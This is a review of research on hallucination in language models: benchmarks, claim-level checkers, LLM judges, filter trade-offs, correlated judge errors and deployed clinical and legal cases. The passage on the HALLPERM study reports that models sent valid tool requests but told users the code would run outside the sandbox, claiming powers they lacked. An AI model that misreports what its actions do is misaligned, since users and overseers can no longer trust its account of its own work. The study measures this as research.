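Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search the web. Its 950 starting questions cover law, medical guidelines and published research (250 each) and programming (200). A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims.

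For law, medicine and research, an automatic judge checks the answers in four steps.

1. A model extracts individual claims, each with its citation.
2. The judge searches the web for the cited source, refining the search up to five times.
3. It opens the full text, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. It decides separately whether the cited source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

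SAFE, an earlier and widely used checker, reads only the short excerpts that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim if the supporting sentence is deep in the document.

Programs rarely cite sources, so for coding questions the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions or function arguments that don't exist. The coding figures are therefore percentages of responses, while the other figures are percentages of the claims checked. For each model, Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims in each of the three cited subjects and 600 coding responses. They tested search with two models.

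| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search substantially lowered both models' hallucination rates on average. The rate was slightly higher with search in two of the eight comparisons, Opus on coding and GPT-5.2 on law, but chance could easily produce differences of two or three points. GPT-5.2's rate on law also varied from 25.7% to 33.5% when Fan and colleagues changed only how much the model reasoned. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is right for Opus but too low for GPT-5.2.

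Newer models do only slightly better without search. In mid-2026, the average hallucination rate was 46.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking, compared with 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and 74.8% for GLM-5.2, compared with 77.1% for the older GLM-4.7. These figures don't show how much search would help the newer models.

The rates without search make the models look worse than they would be in ordinary use, partly because the topics are deliberately obscure. A model also fails the test if it states a true medical fact but cites the wrong guideline, so part of the gain from search comes from making citation easier. On FActScore, a test based on biographies, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 3.7% for GPT-5-thinking without browsing, and a companion chart shows 1.0% with browsing.

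In the subjects that require citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. The model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can treat a reference it invented as if it came from a document. Coding responses improved over the conversation, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

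Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects. In art and research, where they could compare invented works with obscure real ones, models usually declined to discuss the invented works but often guessed about the real ones. A model that searches only when it recognises nothing would therefore not search on many of the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

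### Missing sources and misused sources

The judge's two decisions distinguish invented sources from real sources that the model has misused. Fan and colleagues publish the two failure rates for research questions. Let H be the share of claims that fail either test and R the share whose source does not exist as described. In the remaining share, H − R, the source is real but does not support the claim. The last two columns use this calculation.

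| Model | Source missing or wrong (R) | Source real, claim unsupported (H − R) | Claim supported (100% − H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, missing sources almost disappeared for both models. For GPT-5.2, the share of all claims that misused a real source hardly changed, even though many more claims now had a real source. Among claims with a real source, the share that the source didn't support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

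The models' error rates may differ because the models used different sources. Opus cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers after seeing only a summary. If so, letting the model open the whole document should remove many of these errors. Opus's lower error rate also came partly from using simpler sources, which may not be the ones a specialist needs.

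This test checks only the finished answer, not what the search returned. When a real source fails to support a claim, the model may have misread a good passage, or the search may have given it an irrelevant one. An engineer would need a record of the retrieved passages to know whether to improve the search or the model's reading.

Misuse is also measured less exactly than missing sources. Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students on just over 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. Disagreement of this size could shift a rate by several percentage points, but is unlikely to account for a fall from 84% to 30%.

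### Why an unfaithful statement is easier to check

Suppose a model without documents says that a drug's maximum daily dose is 40 mg, when it is 20 mg. To find the factual error, a reader has to know the dose or look for a reliable source. If the system first retrieves the drug's official label and the model still writes 40 mg, the statement is also unfaithful to the label, which the reader can open. The error is just as dangerous, but the system now has the label showing the correct dose.

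Under Liu and colleagues' definition, retrieval lets a checker use one passage as the reference world W, instead of everything that is true. The checker then has to decide only whether the passage supports a statement, which a person without medical training or a second model can often do. A statement the passage doesn't support is suspect even when nobody knows whether it is true.

This advantage disappears when the source is wrong. An answer that faithfully reports *Casey* will pass a check against its source but still misstate the law. To catch this error, the system needs separate information about the source, such as its date, where it applies and whether a later decision has overruled it. The search can also return a passage that supports a claim but miss a neighbouring passage that contains an exception.

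Checking their 120 claims also took the two students about ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. For software, comparing a sentence with a few paragraphs of prose is harder than looking up a value in a structured database, as Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle does. But the automatic judge makes regular checking affordable. It took about as long as OpenAI's own web-searching model and cost about a third as much, and the searches for ten responses cost 11 cents in total.

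Legal publishers now stress that users can do this checking. Thomson Reuters says that CoCounsel Legal "cites sources you can open and verify" and leaves the final decision to the lawyer. The citations help only if the lawyer opens them, and lawyers have already cited invented cases in court filings that a single search would have exposed. If the case is real but the holding is invented, the lawyer has to read the opinion to find the error.

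## Checking the output before it is shown

Software can compare an answer with its sources before anyone reads it, whereas legal publishers leave lawyers to open the cited sources themselves. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) surveys toolkits that enforce an organisation's rules, typically by blocking a bad answer or showing a preset warning. One toolkit, Guardrails AI, can also send the model a description of the error, request a new answer and check that answer too. Many current hallucination checks use the same loop.

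### From an answer to a set of verdicts

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) presents a typical system, which checks answers about heart disease against the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines.

1. Split the answer. A model breaks the text into claims that each state one fact. It marks statements about the individual patient, because a general guideline can't confirm those.
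2. Find evidence. For each remaining claim, software retrieves the five guideline passages closest to it in meaning.
3. Judge support. A second model reads only those passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
4. Act on the verdicts. The system can pass the answer, block it or have it rewritten. Masimov and colleagues allowed up to three rewrites, with a new check after each.

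Splitting the answer into claims matters because a single verdict on a long answer can hide one wrong dose among many correct sentences. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the splitting model copy each claim word for word, since a paraphrase might silently correct an error. Splitting sometimes goes wrong, and if it drops a claim, no later step checks that claim. In *CREDENCE* (2026), a verifier accepted an imperfect split in 9.5% of 8,800 examples. The rate was 1.5% for Gemini Flash and 10% to 15% for models with publicly available weights.

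The last step is deciding what to do when a claim fails the check, and each option has a drawback. Blocking the whole answer also discards its correct claims. *VERITYGATE* (2026) removes only the claims that fail, which hides them from the reader but doesn't stop the model from producing them. The remaining text could still mislead if the deleted claim was a necessary warning. Rewriting keeps more of the answer but gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

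### Three ways to judge a claim

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text (the evidence) implies another (the claim). A check in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) flags an answer when this probability falls below 0.5. The check can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that the evidence doesn't mention, so it detects claims the evidence doesn't support, and factual errors only indirectly.

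Consistency checks, such as semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, need no evidence. Both generate several more answers to the same question. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT's score as the share of those answers that contradict the first one. Both methods miss an error that the model repeats every time.

These checks can be weak on small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688, and comparing five answers scored 0.638. Three methods, including a language-model judge, did worse than chance because they tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

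A language-model judge receives the evidence, the claim and instructions for the verdict. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven such judges on 3,396 statements about decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. The relevant decision supported a quarter of the statements and contradicted half. The remaining quarter added something the decision did not contain. Every model received the full decision, so a failed search could not cause errors.

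The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly passed 3.5% of the unsupported statements, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 19.2%. On average, the seven judges rejected only 2.2% of the supported statements. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to extract the example statements they modelled the test on.

The judges passed 15.4% of the unsupported additions but only 4.3% of the contradictions. A judge can find a contradiction in one sentence, but has to read the whole decision to establish that something is missing from it. Invented references to other cases were the hardest additions to catch, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled only 24% of them correctly.

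Judges also rely on what they already know. One statement described an appeal about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". This description is legally accurate, and many judges accepted it, though the decision gave only the number of the traffic law. Accepting it might do little harm here, but a judge that fills gaps from memory could also accept a plausible addition that is false.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several judges. A strict majority vote among their seven judges would have been wrong on 4.7% of the statements, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Adding weaker judges doesn't help unless their votes count for less.

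### What a filter does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a filter flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

- It blocks 80 wrong answers and lets 20 through.
- It blocks 90 of the 900 correct answers and lets 810 through.
- Users see 830 answers, of which 20, or 2.4%, are wrong.

In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of wrong answers among those shown is

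e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The filter has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the 170 answers it blocked were correct. This trade-off gets worse as the model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same filter blocks 16 wrong answers and 98 correct ones. That is about six correct answers blocked for each wrong one, compared with about one before.

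*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how much this matters for checking references in scientific papers. It asked 12 language models to judge from memory whether each reference described a real publication with the right title, authors and venue. It did not test whether the publication supports a claim. The next table applies some of the rates measured in this test and the one on court decisions to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

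| Judge and task | Recall | False alarms | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers lost | Wrong, of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the court decision | 96.5% | at most 0.5% | 3 | at most 5 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the court decision | 81% | 11% | 19 | 99 | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, references from memory | 92% | 16% | 8 | 145 | 1.1% |
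| Gemini 2.5 Pro, references from memory | 48% | 5% | 52 | 45 | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, references from memory | 91% | 70% | 9 | 632 | 3.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches about as many errors as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also blocks most of the correct answers, so errors make up a larger share of what remains than they do with Sonnet. Most of the judges given the source raised far fewer false alarms than those without it, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the source.

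Invented references are rare in real papers. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references are false, only one in every six to ten flags from the best independent checkers is correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. Since each flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, a person has to review all of them.

Database access alone did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and each database lacks some real publications. A two-stage system reached 99% recall with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. In this system, a program first compares several databases, then passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, so they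 treat the result as an upper limit.

### A medical checker, audited by hand

Most studies of such systems assume that the checker's verdicts are right. Masimov and colleagues tested this assumption on 160 questions, using four ways of searching the guidelines and three runs of each, for a total of 1,920 checked answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers without seeing the guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini checked them.

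On the first pass, the checker marked 606 claims as refuted. The researchers examined every one, and a practising doctor confirmed the real errors. Only 284 of the claims, or 47%, contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with them, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274 (range 95 to 963).

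These figures put the checker's recall at roughly 39%, since it caught 284 of about 736 wrong claims. The number of missed errors is uncertain, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. The checker also wrongly refuted about 2% of correct claims. Because correct claims were so common, these false alarms made up half of its flags. If an answer contains seven correct claims and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13%.

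Most real errors were small departures from the guideline. Two accepted claims gave the threshold for a fast atrial rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another said the guideline recommends a treatment that it only tells doctors to consider. Masimov and colleagues suggest using a separate program to compare numbers and the strength of recommendations, which would probably have caught four of the five errors the doctor found.

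The final answers still contained 49 false claims that the checker had refuted, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them. In some cases, the checker had refuted a correct claim and the writing model had replaced it with a false one.

The paper's main result is that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging when the rewriting ended. The accepted claims contained about one missed error for every four checked answers, so the true share of answers with an error is probably much higher.

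Repeated checks may help. Any single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors in the audit, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But each run started from a new answer, so some errors may not have appeared in every run. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave a more useful signal. It disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims that the doctor reviewed. A hospital could therefore have a person review disputed claims first. One check cost less than two cents, so the doctor's time would be the main expense.

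### A gate that scores support

A simpler check gives the whole answer one score for how well supported it seems. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, by Angelina Hintsanen, tests a gate that computes a support deficit S from three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3.

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P measures how much the answer's wording overlaps when the question is rephrased. C is the share of the answer's content words that come from the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

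Hintsanen had three models answer 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds, under four conditions. In the first kind, the supplied text contained the answer. In the other four, the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the user demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all questions.

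| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction to abstain without evidence | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction and gate | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The gate by itself passed every correct answer to the ten answerable questions, but when sources disagreed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still hallucinated on 70% of the questions. The model would choose one source and consistently repeat its answer, using words from the text. S is 0.54, just below the threshold, at the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26).

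The instruction handled the conflicts much better but made the two stronger models overcautious on answerable questions. Hintsanen concludes that the two remedies complement each other. The overall results only slightly support this, since adding the gate to the instruction prevented one more hallucination in 150 answers. The full system needs about 22 calls to the model per question.

The best evidence for the gate comes from 100 further questions with no supplied text, on which the model should always abstain. The instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain on 62 of them, and the gate blocked its answers to all 100. But a gate that blocked every answer would also score 100%. Without supplied text, C is zero, so the gate blocks any answer whose A + P is below 1.35. A true answer that the model words differently each time could easily fall below that threshold.

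### Correct format, false meaning

Many output checks test only the format of the text. When a model uses a software tool, it writes a structured request, and a program can check that the request contains only permitted fields. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested 16 models with six simulated tools to see what such a check misses.

A model was asked to run code outside the sandbox, the restricted area that keeps code away from other files. Its tool for running code accepted only one field, the code itself. The model sent a valid request, then wrote to the user that the code would run "outside the sandbox environment with direct filesystem access". This was false because the request could not make the code run outside the sandbox. A format check would have approved the request without checking the claim.

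Across 768 replies, only 0.78% of requests included a risky field that the tool's description did not list, but in 66% of replies the accompanying text claimed or implied a power the model did not have. An instruction to use only the listed fields, and to tell the user if they were not enough, lowered the rate of unlisted risky fields from 0.93% to 0.60%. The rate of replies claiming or implying a power the model lacked rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%.

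The 66% is probably too high as an estimate of false claims. Alam and colleagues searched for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", then asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the matching replies. All replies about the code tool counted as unsafe under both instructions, although refusals were common in the study as a whole, so the count may include replies that mentioned the sandbox only to refuse. The ordinary instruction also encouraged overreach by telling models to attempt tasks that the tool did not appear to support. No real tool ran, so the study measured only what models wrote.

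The sandbox example still shows that a valid request can come with a false description. An engineer needs a second check that compares the description with what the tool did, like the one Tang and colleagues used for empty promises.

### The Licensing Oracle

In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) replace the judge with a lookup in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Their main graph has 118,047 triples about rivers in the United States, mostly from DBpedia, which extracts structured data from Wikipedia. The system works in six steps.

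1. Software retrieves the part of the graph related to the question, following up to three links between facts.
2. A language model writes an answer using those facts.
3. A program called GLiNER finds the names and values in the answer, and the software forms triples from them. "Colorado River is 2334 km long" becomes (Colorado River, length, 2334000), with the length in metres.
4. The software looks for each triple in the graph.
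5. It tests each triple against seven rules written in SHACL, a standard language for describing valid data. For example, a river's source must be higher than its mouth, its length must be positive, and its tributaries must be rivers.
6. If any triple fails either test, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it shows the answer.

A claim missing from the graph already fails at step 4, so the rules can reject only claims that the graph contains. They therefore guard against errors in the database. Rules can also be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest testing claims about philosophical influence by checking whether the two people's lifespans overlap. This test would block the story about Galileo teaching Aristotle, but it would also block the true claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who lived more than 1,500 years later.

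Ackermann and Emanuilov compared the oracle with unaided models, fine-tuning and ordinary retrieval.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with text retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
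| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

Retrieval produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. The oracle was supposed to handle the remaining questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it gave no false answers to questions the graph could not support, and that every answer it approved was correct. They also report that 100% of its abstentions were appropriate, compared with 56.7% for the model they had fine-tuned to abstain. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, the oracle answered 89.0% correctly, again with no false answers to unsupported questions.

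If these results hold, the system abstained on nearly all the questions that ordinary retrieval gets wrong and lost almost no correct answers, a much better result than any other check in this section achieved.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison does not isolate the oracle's effect, because the system that used the oracle also retrieved facts from a graph instead of from text. Ackermann and Emanuilov did not test graph retrieval without the oracle. Some of the errors may have disappeared because the graph gave the model cleaner facts.

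The comparison with fine-tuning is even weaker. The fine-tuned models were versions of Gemma 3 4B, which answered 16.7% of questions correctly before fine-tuning. The text retrieval system used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which answered 50.1% correctly without retrieval. A fair test would have added retrieval to Gemma or fine-tuned a stronger model.

Gemma's scores are also suspiciously low. The questions about rivers had five options, so Ackermann and Emanuilov put random chance at 20%. Gemma scored below that even before fine-tuning, and the version fine-tuned on facts scored below 10%. Gemma may have often failed to answer in the expected form, or the stated chance level may be wrong. Either way, we can't tell from these scores how much knowledge the training destroyed. Low accuracy is less suspicious in the model trained to abstain, because each abstention lowers it.

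The systems also answered different numbers of questions. The text retrieval system answered 23,781, more than the 17,726 in the dataset. A later table shows the same 89.1% accuracy for the oracle but lists only 1,997 river questions. Each condition ran only once. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 39 percentage points over thousands of questions, but a single training run is little evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve with other settings.

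The oracle rejected only 50% of the claims that broke its rules. It should have rejected all of them, because under the published procedure a claim passes only if it is in the graph and breaks no rule. Either the software differed from the description or it failed to apply some of the rules.

### What abstention precision measures

Abstention precision is calculated only from the questions that a system declines:

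abstention precision = appropriate abstentions / all abstentions.

The oracle's perfect score does not show that it makes no false claims, although Ackermann and Emanuilov write that it guarantees this. A system that rightly declined ten questions and gave false answers to the other 990 would also score 100%. Fine-tuning's score of 56.7% is hard to interpret too. They compare it with a chance level of 50%, but a system that abstained at random would score whatever share of the questions called for abstention.

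The other two measures, false answers to unsupported questions and the accuracy of approved answers, do cover the answers that users see. But all three measures use the graph as the standard. The oracle blocks a claim when the graph does not contain it, and that block counts as appropriate for the same reason. If the software extracts every claim perfectly, a perfect score follows from the definitions.

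Ackermann and Emanuilov assumed this, but they acknowledge that real extraction errors could block valid claims or approve wrong ones. In their own example, the graph stores the Colorado River's length as 2334000.0 and the extractor produces 2334000, so a strict text comparison would reject the correct answer. A worse problem is that if the extractor finds no claims, the published procedure has nothing to reject and shows the whole answer unchecked.

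The graph can also be wrong. A language model supplied about 15% of its attributes, mostly alternative river names and missing measurements. If the model invented a river's length, the oracle would accept that length, and a test built from the same data would mark it correct. Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend repeating the test with data from people or authoritative sources.

They also write that the oracle trades some coverage for precision through "false abstentions", where it declines questions it should have answered. That is likely in practice, but it is inconsistent with an abstention precision of 100%. The system did not answer 1,818 of the 16,626 questions correctly. If every approved answer was right, all 1,818 were abstentions, and 100% precision would mean that the graph did not support an answer to any of them. That is surprising, because the questions came from the same river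 data as the graph.

### Claims that no graph can settle

Some gaps are practical. A graph may lack a fact, hold an outdated one or blur two relations, such as "has mouth" and "flows into". The oracle also can't determine which Colorado an ambiguous question refers to or confirm a conclusion that combines several facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov list all of these as limitations. A better graph, with dates added, and further software could fix many of them.

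Other claims can't be checked against stored facts. Checking a promise that security is coming requires the record of the call, and a prediction can't be checked until the event happens. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves exclude subjective judgements, creative writing and open-ended conversation.

Statements that something does not exist are particularly risky. Suppose an assistant says that two drugs do not interact. The graph may list no interaction because researchers looked and found none, or because nobody entered one. The oracle would decline to answer unless the graph explicitly recorded that the combination is safe. This is cautious, but it leaves a question that doctors often ask unanswered.

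An answer can also recommend the wrong treatment even when every fact in it has been confirmed. Software can check a drug's maximum dose, the patient's age and a kidney test result against a graph that stores them, but whether the patient should take the drug depends on how those facts relate to one another and on what the patient wants.

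## What still gets through when remedies are combined

A hospital or law firm can combine retrieval, a cautious model and an output check, so that each removes some of the errors the others leave. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, retrieval removes 60% of those errors, and a checker catches 70% of the rest. The share of generated claims that are wrong and still reach the user is then

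0.10 × (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.012, or 1.2%.

But a report contains many claims. If the model generates 50, each with an independent 1.2% chance of being an error that survives, the chance that at least one error survives is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%.

The calculation also assumes that the checker works as well on errors that survive retrieval as on other errors. If those errors are harder to spot and the checker catches only 40% of them, 2.4% of claims are wrong and the chance of at least one surviving error rises to 70%. This is plausible, because on HalluHard's research questions, most of the errors that survived search misused a real source, and the automatic judge was less reliable on those. The cardiology checker that Masimov and colleagues audited caught only about 39% of wrong claims.

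Errors in real reports also tend to come in groups, for example when a model misreads one document and builds several statements on it. When this happens, fewer reports contain errors, but each affected report contains more of them.

### Do checks miss the same errors?

A second check adds little if it accepts the same false claims as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checks both accept:

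p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each check accepts, and ρ is the correlation between the checks' mistakes. If one check accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, only 0.5% get past both when their mistakes are independent. If the weaker check accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% get past both, and the weaker check adds nothing.

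Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. When they used one type of probe to read the verdicts from the models' activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the example above, both checks would then accept 2.9% of false claims if the models came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different families, four to six times the rate for independent checks.

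Companies often choose a checker from a different developer so that the two models are less likely to make the same mistakes. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the benefit was small. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family. The models in these tests judged fixed claims, and the researchers expect that errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another has written.

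They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer gives both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The share of shared errors it exposed ranged from 5% to 78% in the main comparison.

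Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, which is the kind of judgement an entailment checker makes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

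All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Some of the errors are debatable, because the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. That could inflate the overlap in the models' errors, though human annotators shared far fewer of their errors than the models did.

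The overlap also appears on maths problems, where right answers are less debatable. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Voting cannot fix these failures, because no model gives the right answer. However, the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong.

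Better models may not help with this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. A different kind of software does not necessarily make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised programs built to give verdicts. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one of these programs made with confidence.

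Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors, but many still get through. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude missed 57.3% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 missed 43.3%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Song also could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews.

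Checks that rely on different evidence overlap less. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), researchers planted 346 errors in a chain of four AI agents, each working from the previous agent's text. After the first stage, a GPT-4o judge caught 72.0% of the errors and a check against retrieved documents caught 91.9%. If their misses were independent, together they would catch

1 − 0.28 × 0.081 = 97.7%,

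which is exactly what they did catch. By the end of the chain, however, 23.7% of the errors escaped both checks. The largest drop came at the second stage, where agents turned raw figures into calculated ones, so that the original false number no longer appeared in the text. A team that runs its checks only on the final report therefore loses much of their value.

### Summaries of hospital records

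The best recent data on a deployed system come from a preprint of August 2026 by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises a patient's notes inside the hospital's record system, at seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the design:

1. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters.
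2. The researchers built an automatic detector that splits a summary into single facts and flags hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries.
3. Physicians checked its verdicts on five more summaries and agreed with 96.95% of them.
4. The detector then examined the other 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 facts, and flagged 11.79%.

The headline 12% is a share of facts, not summaries. The average summary had about 60 facts, and the detector flagged seven. If the flagged facts were spread at all evenly, almost every summary contained at least one of them.

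The detector makes mistakes. It disagreed with the physicians on nine of 295 facts, or 3%. If the same proportion held throughout, the true rate would be between about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, and about 15%, if all nine were misses. Even this range is uncertain because the comparison covered only five summaries.

The tool also used, on average, only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes repeat one another and many are routine, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of what mattered, but a summary can't report an allergy that appears only in a note the tool didn't use. The selection was also unstable. When the tool summarised the same case again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so what a doctor learns about a patient may depend on which version the tool produces.

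Other studies found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. The study tested 18 experimental set-ups and counted sentences, each of which can contain several facts. Neither difference alone seems large enough to explain an eightfold gap, and the task, the model and the reviewers' strictness probably all contributed.

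A pilot at Stanford tested a system with more layers, which drafted and refined a summary of a hospital stay, checked it for hallucinations and linked it to its sources before a physician reviewed it. The researchers concluded that such systems can work in active care "with minimal safety risk" (quoted in epocrates, 2026). The result is encouraging, but the safety data came from the physicians' own reports, so they exclude any errors the physicians did not notice.

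### Invented citations in court

Courts provide a longer record of errors that got past every safeguard. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of legal decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, not if the other side merely alleged it.

On 9 June 2026 the database held 1,598 cases worldwide, 496 of which involved licensed attorneys (American Legal Blogger, 2026). By 23 November the worldwide total had reached 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The US total was 1,058 at the start of June (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026) and 1,240 by late July (Langham, 2026).

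New cases have become less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Recent counts may still rise, because a court can take months to rule on a filing and Charlotin then has to find the decision. Meanwhile, lawyers have been using AI more. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The drop in cases despite this growing use suggests that the risk per filing has declined.

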